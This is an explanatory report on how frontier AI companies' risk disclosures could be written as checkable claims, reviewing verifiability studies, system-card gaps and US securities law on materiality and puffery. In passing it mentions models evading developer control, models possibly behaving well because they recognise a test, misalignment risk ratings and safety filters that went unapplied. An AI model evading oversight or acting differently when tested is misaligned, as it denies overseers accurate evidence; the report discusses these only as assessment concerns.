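# Writing frontier AI risk disclosures as checkable factual claims

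## What do AI companies publish about catastrophic risk, and what makes a statement checkable?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, publish documents about the catastrophes those models might cause. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or escape its developer's control. The documents describe how the company tests for such dangers, which results would alarm it, and what protections it has in place. Outsiders can check some of these statements but have to take many others on trust, and those are often worded so vaguely that even someone with full access to the company could not show them to be wrong.

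### The three documents

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its protections or halt. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic has issued nine versions of its own. Anthropic's chief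 executive and a designated safety officer propose the changes, and its board approves them.

A *system card* is the report on safety tests and their results that a company publishes when it releases a model. Some companies call it a model card or model report. Companies usually use it to report the results of *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause a catastrophe. California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the day of release, and accepts a system card for this purpose. The state left the content largely to the companies. Legislative staff noted in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

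A *risk report* is a company's written assessment of the overall risk from its models and protections, and it covers more than one model's test results. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 and a second in August. The company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a new one every three to six months, whether or not a model comes out. The company's own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the safety officer approve it. The board then receives it with staff comments on the draft. The company also publishes a version, from which it may cut trade secrets and anything that could help an attacker. Between these other publications, Anthropic releases standalone reports on particular incidents, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which form a looser fourth group.

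Regulators, corporate customers, outside researchers and the companies' own staff all read these documents for different purposes. A customer wants to know whether to buy, and a regulator whether to look more closely. Investors have recently joined them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion. The company that writes the documents has a commercial interest in releasing the model, which is a good reason to want statements that others can test, though it doesn't prove that anything in the documents is wrong.

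Even the name of the danger needs care. California's legislators defined "catastrophic risk" in SB 53, a transparency law of September 2025. The enacted text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

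- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the words, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and deals with the statutory definition in separate documents. An incident that killed 60 people could be a catastrophe under the statute but fall well short of one under Anthropic's policy. The claim "catastrophic risk is low" therefore has at least two meanings.

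### What a checkable claim contains

The idea of making AI claims testable by outsiders goes back to a workshop in April 2019. AI developers were publishing ethics principles at the time, but outsiders could not tell whether the developers followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", which they defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. Their examples of what companies might claim ranged from "The cloud services on which our AI systems run are secure" to a general promise to act in line with society's interests. They wrote that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess with public information. They modeled their proposal on safety engineering in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers must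 supply evidence for a claim and explain how the evidence supports it. They acknowledged in a footnote that not all important claims can be verified. Much of the later work has focused on auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, argues for outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information.

A *checkable claim*, then, is a statement specific enough that a named kind of evidence, open to a named kind of reader, would show it true or false. A *narrative statement* is a description, assurance or explanation that gives no test by which anyone could find it false. An invented company could write either of these about the same week's work:

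> We tested the model extensively for biological risk and have strong safeguards.

> From 3 to 7 March 2026, we tested version 2.1 of the model, which we released on 2 April, on 200 unpublished questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The model had ten attempts at each question, with all filters off. At least one attempt passed under our published scoring guide on fewer than 80 questions. Our outside auditor holds the questions and all 2,000 answers. A count of 80 or more, or a log showing another version or other settings, would prove this account false.

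Nobody would call the longer sentence elegant, but it has five parts that the short one lacks.

A checkable statement specifies the exact model it covers, such as version 2.1 in a given week. "The model" could mean any of several versions saved during training, and companies keep changing a model's filters and settings after release. Anthropic's risk reports address this with a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, on which the facts in the report are supposed to be true.

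The property it asserts is a count of questions passed, while the short sentence has only "biological risk". It is hard to find a property with a single meaning. Anthropic (2026) recounts in its log of policy changes that one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research depended on whether models could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that progress itself doubles in speed or that researchers become twice as productive, which does not necessarily double progress. Two honest people could therefore have looked at the same facts and disagreed about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic rewrote the definition within six weeks.

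The next part is the method, which here is ten attempts, no filters and a published scoring guide. Results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the prompts, tools, extra training and number of attempts that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Readers could not have learned this from the scores alone. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

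The fourth part is the evidence and who can see it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a proposal addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, sorts evidence into three tiers. Authors would publish whatever is harmless, show confidential reviewers what would be dangerous to make public, and withhold only what those reviewers could not safely handle. They could still mention a finding based on evidence they can show to nobody, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or that its protections are adequate.

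Last, the sentence states what would refute it. This is the part drafters are most likely to leave out, I suspect because it seems to invite attack. It also does the most to make the other four parts precise, because drafters can't name a refuting result without first deciding what they measured and how.

The longer sentence covers only half of the short one. It leaves out *safeguards*, the measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as filtering requests, restricting access or securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). "Strong safeguards" would need a separate sentence, probably several. A reader also does not know why 80 is the number to worry about.

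A checkable claim can be false or unimportant. If the auditor counts 95 passes, the company's claim is false but still checkable. Under SB 53, a developer's release report must give the company's web address and the languages the model supports, and anyone can quickly confirm both. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in frontier AI, more important claims tend to be harder to check. Researchers can often rerun a routine capability benchmark, they argue, while a conclusion that a model poses low risk to society usually comes with no method that anyone could trace. Their evidence is a broad comparison of types of claim rather than a count of sentences, but the pattern is plausible. If so, a company pushed to write checkable claims could fill its pages with minor, uncontroversial facts and leave its major assurances as vague as before.

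A claim can be checkable even if the public can't check it. In the invented example, only the auditor can count the answers, so everyone else has to trust the auditor. Whether that is better than trusting the company depends on how much the auditor saw and who pays for the audit.

### Five kinds of statement

Checking a statement means different things for different kinds of statements. The table shows five kinds of statements about one imaginary filter that blocks questions about biological weapons.

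| Kind | Example | What checking it means |
|---|---|---|
| Past fact | "An outside team attacked the filter for two weeks in May." | Find the contract and the logs, and ask the team. |
| Measurement | "The filter stopped 480 of 500 test requests." | Recount the results, or run the test again. |
| Description of a current control | "The filter screens every request to the model." | Inspect the running system, look for traffic that goes around it, and come back later. |
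| Promise | "We will repeat the test every three months." | Wait for the date and compare. |
| Judgement or forecast | "The remaining risk of misuse is low." | Examine the premises and the reasoning. |

Sentences in these disclosures often mix fact and judgement. Anthropic sensibly divides its risk reports into "factual information" and "risk analyses", but the factual part includes a discussion of how effective the company's protections are, which is partly a judgement. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest sorting statements by use instead. In their scheme, a test score is descriptive until the writer relies on it to argue that a model is fit to release, and then the writer needs to give the reader more evidence.

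Past facts are the simplest of the five to check, provided somebody kept records. Measurements are more complicated. Vishwarupe and colleagues give another example, "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench", where HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests. To repeat the test, an outsider needs the requests, the rules for judging the answers, the scoring guide and the exact model version. A second result near 94% would confirm the number, but it wouldn't show whether those requests resemble what a determined attacker would send, or whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test.

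Descriptions of current controls become outdated, and they can be wrong about cases nobody thought to check. If Anthropic had written in February 2026 that its biological-weapons filters screened all traffic to its most capable models, the statement would have been checkable but false. The company disclosed in August that the filters had not run on conversations between its models and outside contractors for eleven months, up to April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that turned off the blocking had also turned off the logging. A member of the public who tested the ordinary product would presumably have seen the filter work as described. Only someone who could list and test every route to the models would have found the gap.

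Whether a promise can be checked depends mostly on its wording. In its first year under its framework, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval it had set itself, and reported the lapse. Three days hardly matter for safety, but the specific interval made the delay a clear breach, which a promise to test "regularly" would not have done. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, but it means that precise promises have drawbacks for the company that makes them, and that the company can respond by promising less.

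A statement needs more than a date to be checkable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal from February 2026 to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's protections. By 1 January 2027, the method was to match or beat the combined findings of participants in the company's public reward scheme. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October. Anyone can compare those dates, but the criterion was whether the in-house findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Applying it means weighing a few serious discoveries against many minor ones, and Anthropic made that judgment itself.

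Judgements and forecasts are the hardest statements to check, and they express the conclusions that readers care about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) on numbered claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and "Threat modeling is sufficient". The numbering lets a critic identify exactly which step fails, but "low" and "sufficient" have no agreed measure. The Next Web reported that Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in that report, while maintaining that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". It is hard to see what finding would show either rating to be false.

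Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens does little to show which risk estimate is right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 1,000. A year without one has a 99% chance if the first expert is right and a 99.9% chance if the second is, so it favours the second by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. It would take about 250 such years to favour the lower estimate by ten to one, and the AI models would have to stay the same throughout.

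A reviewer can assess whether the evidence supports the judgement. METR (2026) did this for part of Anthropic's February report, which put the catastrophic risk from models that automate research at "very low". With access to some non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, and cited problems in the reasoning and in the interpretation of results. This finding concerns the report's argument, so the risk may still have been very low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August edition, was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers in that position can test whether the conclusions follow from the facts they are given, but they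 have to take those facts largely on trust.

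## How much of what the companies publish can a reader check today?

A reader with only the published documents can check a minority of the claims in them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest this, but their figures range from under 4% to almost 40% because they counted different things in different documents. They mostly measured whether a company had published enough for someone to test a claim, so a claim they counted as uncheckable may still be true.

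### Counts of individual claims

Two studies from 2026 graded claims one at a time. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers and assessed whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. Its six-field rubric measured whether someone else could reproduce the claim. By this standard, 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

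The rest failed mainly for three reasons. Some wording was ambiguous, as a phrase like "strong safeguards" would be. Some test descriptions were incomplete. Some tests depended on material that readers couldn't access, such as questions the company kept private. Wording is the easiest of these to fix, at least if the company knows what it measured, and a company can usually complete a test description from its own records. Access is harder to provide because some questions about making a pathogen would be dangerous to publish.

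Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. It covers about four claims per document, and even if those had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. The choice of claims also matters, because a grader who picked the headline assurances in a system card would presumably get a worse result than one who picked test scores.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. Mahule used a three-point scale based on guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. The remaining 42% or so fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported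 and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

Mahule estimates that between 33.5% and 42.8% of claims overall are well supported. The range comes from resampling the claims many times, so it accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for a grader who was too strict or too lenient. The documents studied also differ from frontier companies' system cards. They come from Hugging Face, which mainly hosts models that anyone can download, and many of its cards come from small teams that have no safety framework and no reason to test for biological weapons. The finding about safety claims may suggest what system cards are like, but the study didn't measure them.

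Both studies have a single author, so it is hard to know how often another grader would have agreed. A larger project, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea. Two people separately scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. They agreed on 89.4% of the scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. If a second grader had disagreed with Chaudhury that often, about six of the 61 verdicts would have changed. If all six had changed in the same direction, the verifiable share would have been roughly 11% or 31% instead of 21%.

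### What the test reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked at fewer documents in much more detail. They compared the system cards of three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models have since been replaced, so the results are historical, but no other comparison shows so precisely what was missing from the cards. The comparison covered only benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) for chemical and biological risks. It assessed the cards against STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

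Two analysts independently graded most of the tests, and all three authors then met to resolve differences. For Gemini, only one analyst made the first assessment. The authors sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. The procedure was careful, but all three authors had also helped write the checklist. The checklist was published after the system cards, so the companies had not written the cards to meet it.

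Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one company, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No single test met as many, even partly. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's best test at least partly met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19.

Each company disclosed something that another left out. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory work. Google gave confidence intervals for its results, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave human experts' scores, but none gave both. OpenAI also explained clearly how it changed another test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark.

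Some of the omissions could have misled a careful reader. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. These results would have been useful to readers worried that the model could give novices expert help.

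The o3 card had a subtler problem, because the score it reported may well have been checkable but didn't support the conclusion a reader would naturally draw from it. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which looks like no progress. It had used a version in which each question has one correct answer to pick. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may have stopped distinguishing between good models. OpenAI could hardly have followed SecureBio's recommendation to use the harder version, which came out after the card, but it could have warned readers about its choice of version.

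None of the companies met the remaining seven criteria, and Reed and colleagues single out three of those. No company printed an example question from its benchmarks. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge without showing whether they tested factual recall or planning, which are very different abilities. No company described its elicitation in full, so readers could not tell how much more the model might have done with better prompts or more attempts. No company specified what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came fairly close to doing so by setting thresholds for individual benchmarks, but it did not explain how several results together would raise or lower its assessment of the model.

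Companies have reasons for some of these gaps. An example question might help an attacker or leak into a future model's training data, and details of elicitation can be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies redact the sensitive words in a single example and show the full elicitation details to an outside party who can vouch for them. They also accept that companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole rather than commit to a number. A company that does so could still publish, in advance, examples of results that would worry it.

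These were among the most detailed system cards of their time. Some other companies had published none for their leading models, or had written too little about biological risks for a useful comparison. The industry average in 2025 was therefore probably worse.

A far larger dataset shows similar gaps, although its evidence is shallower. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a monitoring tool that gathers published benchmark results from leaderboards, testing software and voluntary contributions. It held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of scoring, software checked whether the record included a few settings that anyone repeating the test would need. Ordinary benchmarks required only two, the temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are) and the maximum answer length.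 Even so, 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one required setting. In tests of models as agents, every record lacked the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the model.

In 180 cases where both a developer and a third party had reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the third parties gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none. Reuel and colleagues looked for 28 items of documentation for each benchmark, including its goals, intended uses and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them.

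The 96.5% is not the share of system-card claims that nobody can check. The tool depends on what its sources put in a standard format, so a record might omit a setting that a company printed deep in a PDF. Most of the benchmarks also measure general ability, not catastrophic risk. But the standard was lenient, since a record could pass without giving the hardware or the random seed, the number that lets someone repeat the same sequence of random choices.

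The tool also shows that only one party had published a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In 181 groups of results, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of those groups the scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold. Some of those gaps must come from chance or from different settings, but a reader often can't tell which because the settings are missing.

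Safety benchmarks were partly an exception, with only 0.8% of their results coming from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. Mahule's finding that safety claims are the least well supported is probably about something different, which would explain why the two seem to conflict. Anyone with access to a model can run a public safety benchmark on it, but few people outside the company can run its private test of whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

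Even when outsiders have the test questions, the model may have seen them during training, which can inflate its score. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they studied adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Most of the companies published evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. To meet Wan and colleagues' demanding standard for reproducibility, a company had to release both the code and the prompts.

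### The system cards of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a grading of more recent system cards. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas. They chose their own weights for the indicators, did not all grade every area, and kept their individual grades confidential. A reader can therefore check much of the evidence behind a grade but not how the panel used it to reach that grade.

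An appendix summarises what each company disclosed about its leading model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all described tests for biological and chemical risks, though xAI did not assign its model a risk level. The institute found no details of any such tests in the documents for the leading models of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, so those documents contain no claims on this subject for a reader to check.

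Parts of the OpenAI material look easier to check than the 2025 cards. For GPT-5.5, the company described a test with three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. It gave the same test to 12 scientists with PhDs and reported that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. OpenAI placed the model below its "Critical" level partly because it fell short of numerical thresholds set beforehand on the most relevant tests. This comes close to specifying what would have changed the conclusion, which none of the three cards did a year earlier.

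Anthropic relied more on expert opinion for Claude Opus 4.7. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tested the model and found that it was good at synthesising published work but weak at anything requiring a novel approach. The company acknowledged that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and applied strong protections anyway. The experts' impressions may well be more informative than a multiple-choice score, but they are harder for others to check, because another eleven experts might reach a different view.

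Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, though it disclosed and described the changes. Some of the evidence the institute cites for this model comes from a report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. A reader checking a claim about the released model has to work out which results still apply to it.

The appendix records which tests a company described but doesn't assess them criterion by criterion, as Reed and colleagues did, so it can't show whether the 2026 cards would have met the seven criteria that everyone missed in 2025. The panel's grades are even less suited to that purpose. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and no other company more than a D+. But the indicators for that grade include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit the development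 of superintelligence, which have little to do with whether a reader can check its claims.

The Future of Life Institute says it could not verify individual claims and had to "assume official reports are truthful". It also could not easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that had published little about them. For example, companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies' public disclosures against promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 52% overall but only 17% for securing model weights, where 11 companies got zero. Some of those companies may have had excellent security but not disclosed it.

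Readers often learn little about outside testing either. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many system cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Sometimes the evaluator or the company publishes more elsewhere. The institute's expert panel complained that hardly any company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that developers paid some of the outside testers. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it acknowledged that the testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

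It isn't clear whether disclosure is getting better or worse. Wan and colleagues reported that the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but much of that drop could come from changes in their method. They replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged, made several others stricter, and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Only seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, down from 14. Some of the decline was real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

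Reed and colleagues had the opposite impression, that model reporting had become more detailed over time. Both could be right. The transparency index covers everything from training data to water use, while Reed and colleagues looked at tests for biological and chemical risks, to which the leading companies have devoted increasing attention. A company can disclose less about how it built a model while writing more about the model's dangers.

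### Why the percentages disagree

The 21%, the 38% and the 3.5% of results with complete basic settings can't be meaningfully averaged or ranked, because even a single study can yield very different figures depending on how partial results are counted. Mahule's 38% becomes 80% if partly supported claims count as well. Reed and colleagues' results could be reported as 35% of criteria fully met or 70% at least partly met. Neither number describes an actual system card, because the study scores each criterion by the best result from any of the three companies.

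The studies also count different things. Chaudhury and Mahule counted claims, Reuel and colleagues counted test results, and Wan and colleagues counted indicators for a whole company. A company could gain a point on the transparency index by disclosing how much water it used for training without making its statements about bioweapons any easier to check. A stricter standard also doesn't reliably produce a lower figure. Reuel and colleagues asked for only two settings on most benchmarks but found the fewest passes, probably because their records came from leaderboards and databases that left those settings out.

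No study weighted its claims by importance, so a system card full of minor, reproducible scores would do well on a count of claims.

Still, almost all of the studies show that companies publish results much more readily than the conditions that produced them. Every record that Reuel and colleagues collected had a score, but only about 6% included the temperature. Chaudhury found that incomplete test descriptions were one of the main causes of failure, and Reed and colleagues found no full account of elicitation in three of the best system cards available. The studies aren't fully independent, since Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both STREAM and the transparency index, and Kevin Klyman on both the index and *Evaluation Cards*. But they used different documents and methods, so they are unlikely to have all found the same gap by accident.

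There is less evidence that companies seldom specify in advance what would prove them wrong. It comes mainly from the three 2025 cards, and OpenAI's numerical thresholds for GPT-5.5 suggest that practice may have changed since. The evidence that safety claims are less well supported than other claims comes largely from Mahule's single-author study.

Part of the gap would be easy to close. If one company in 2025 had copied the best practice of its two rivals on every criterion, it could have met 16 of the 23 at least partly, without any new science or access for outsiders.

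## What does securities regulation show about vague and specific risk statements?

Other companies had reasons to prefer vague wording before AI companies did. For decades, US law has required companies to warn investors about risks, so courts have often had to decide which kinds of statement can be false. They tend to hold companies to precise statements of fact but not to general assurances. Lawyers have responded with long lists of general warnings, although limited evidence suggests that investors learn more from specific ones. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus contains both general and specific warnings.

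### The duty to list risks

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. For its first sale, an initial public offering (IPO), it usually files a Form S-1, which is mostly the prospectus that investors read. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the company to discuss the "material factors" that make buying its shares "speculative or risky". In law, a factor is *material* if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it in deciding whether to buy.

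According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, SEC guidance from 1964 asked for a summary of the main risks of speculative offerings. In 1982 the SEC turned this into a rule for all offerings, and in 2005 it extended the rule to annual and quarterly reports. In 2020 the SEC amended the rule to replace "most significant factors" with "material factors", hoping to shorten the lists of risks.

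An SEC rule requires companies to put each risk under a subheading that describes it and explain concisely how it affects them. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and companies that include them anyway must put them at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors". The discussion has no maximum length, but if it runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front. The rule doesn't require a probability, a measurement or the evidence behind a warning, so a company can comply without writing anything that a reader could test.

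Risk factors are now among the longest parts of a typical annual report, though the SEC originally intended them to be much shorter. *One Idea To Fix The SEC's Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Hakki, Nallengara and Ebersole, 2026) cites SEC chairman Paul Atkins's observation in February 2026 that people once expected two or three pages.

Companies write long, generic risk warnings mostly because they fear lawsuits. If a company leaves out a risk that then comes true, shareholders who lost money may sue over the omission, whereas an unnecessary warning only makes the filing slightly longer. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026), companies and industry groups told the SEC that year that risk sections had grown because they discourage opportunistic suits, and that shareholders did not find them useful. The companies were asking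 for legal protection at the time, so they had a motive to say this, but academic evidence points the same way. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* that judges and SEC staff were less likely to fault longer, more standardised warnings, so lawyers who write generic ones may be serving their clients well.

SEC Chair Paul Atkins wants to change the incentive for companies to list nearly every contingency. He argued in a speech that they could then concentrate on the risks distinctive to their business, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). The options include a standard set of baseline risks that companies would not need to repeat and protection from liability for leaving out generic risks, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*.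 The law firm Foley & Lardner noted in *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) that Atkins had only sketched the idea, and that omissions from risk factors have long been used in both SEC enforcement and private suits. Investors who commented generally defended robust disclosure.

Either reform would probably make the documents shorter, but it is less clear that they would become more specific, since deleting a generic paragraph doesn't add the missing fact. It could also be hard to decide what counts as generic for an AI developer. For example, every company faces a risk of cyberattack, but very few face a risk that their own product will carry one out.

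### When a fact matters enough

The modern definition of materiality comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*. TSC's shareholders had voted on a sale of the company to its largest shareholder, National Industries, and one of them complained that the documents for the vote had left out facts about how much control National already had. A lower court had asked whether a shareholder *might* consider such facts important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too easy to meet. It asked instead whether there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important, or in other words, would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The justices feared that a lower standard would lead frightened managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", though judging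 by the length of the documents, managers did so anyway.

That test works well for events that have happened but is harder to apply to possible ones, which the Court addressed in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger when it was. Shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher price that came with the deal. The Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, balanced against each other and judged in light of the company's activity as a whole. A merger is about the largest event that can happen to a small company, so merger talks can be material even when they are unlikely to succeed.

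The same reasoning can make a very unlikely catastrophe material. Imagine an AI company worth $500 billion, whose experts see a 1 in 1,000 chance that an accident in the coming year will make its shares worthless. The expected loss is

$$0.001 \times \$500\text{ billion} = \$0.5\text{ billion},$$

or 0.1% of the company's value. A 50% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit has the same expected cost, and any lawyer would disclose that lawsuit. The Court spoke of a balance and didn't tell anyone to multiply, but multiplying shows how the two factors trade off.

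If a new test then persuades the experts that the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss rises to $5 billion and the company's value falls by $4.5 billion, or 0.9%. A reasonable investor would very likely want to know. But experts can honestly differ by a factor of ten about a risk like this, and there is no record of past catastrophes to settle the disagreement. One company could therefore treat the result as plainly material while another dismissed it, and each could defend its decision.

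A more basic problem with using this test for catastrophic risks is that shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of roughly $13 million per life to value safety measures. At that figure, if the accident kills 100,000 people, the harm is $1.3 trillion, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of it has an expected cost to the public of $1.3 billion. If the accident kills 10 million people, the expected cost to the public rises to $130 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is $0.5 billion in both cases.

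In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures with financial consequences. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after it sent out a faulty software update. One person's view doesn't define the reasonable investor, but the attitude is rational for someone deciding how to invest, since no asset would hold its value if civilisation ended. AI statutes that borrow the word "material", as California's does, will need to specify whose decisions the information must matter to.

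### Praise, opinions and half-truths

A company's statement may be too vague to be false, even on an important subject. Lawyers call this *puffery*, and courts reason that no sensible investor relies on it. In a 2009 case, shareholders of JPMorgan Chase sued over its part in the accounting fraud at Enron, an energy company. The bank had described its risk management as "highly disciplined", but a federal appeals court in New York held that the phrase was too general to support a claim. Cigna, an insurer, had written that it had policies and procedures for complying with government health programme rules. Regulators later barred it from enrolling new customers in some plans because of serious violations. In 2019 the same court found Cigna's statements so generic that investors could not reasonably have relied on them.

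These sentences look much like those in AI safety documents. "We have strong safeguards" would presumably get the same treatment as "highly disciplined" risk management. "Our filter screens every request" probably wouldn't, because one unscreened request would prove it false.

Massey Energy, a coal company, made both specific and vague statements about safety. It regularly published the rate at which its miners suffered injuries that kept them off work, and compared itself favourably with the rest of the industry. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors alleged that Massey had understated the rate, and a federal judge allowed their suit to go ahead. Investors can check a published rate by counting the injuries again. Prosecutors separately charged the chief executive, Don Blankenship, over a statement, made after the explosion, that the company strove to comply with all regulations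 at all times. In 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety rules but acquitted him of the charges over the statement. Juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear whether the statement's vague wording led to the acquittal.

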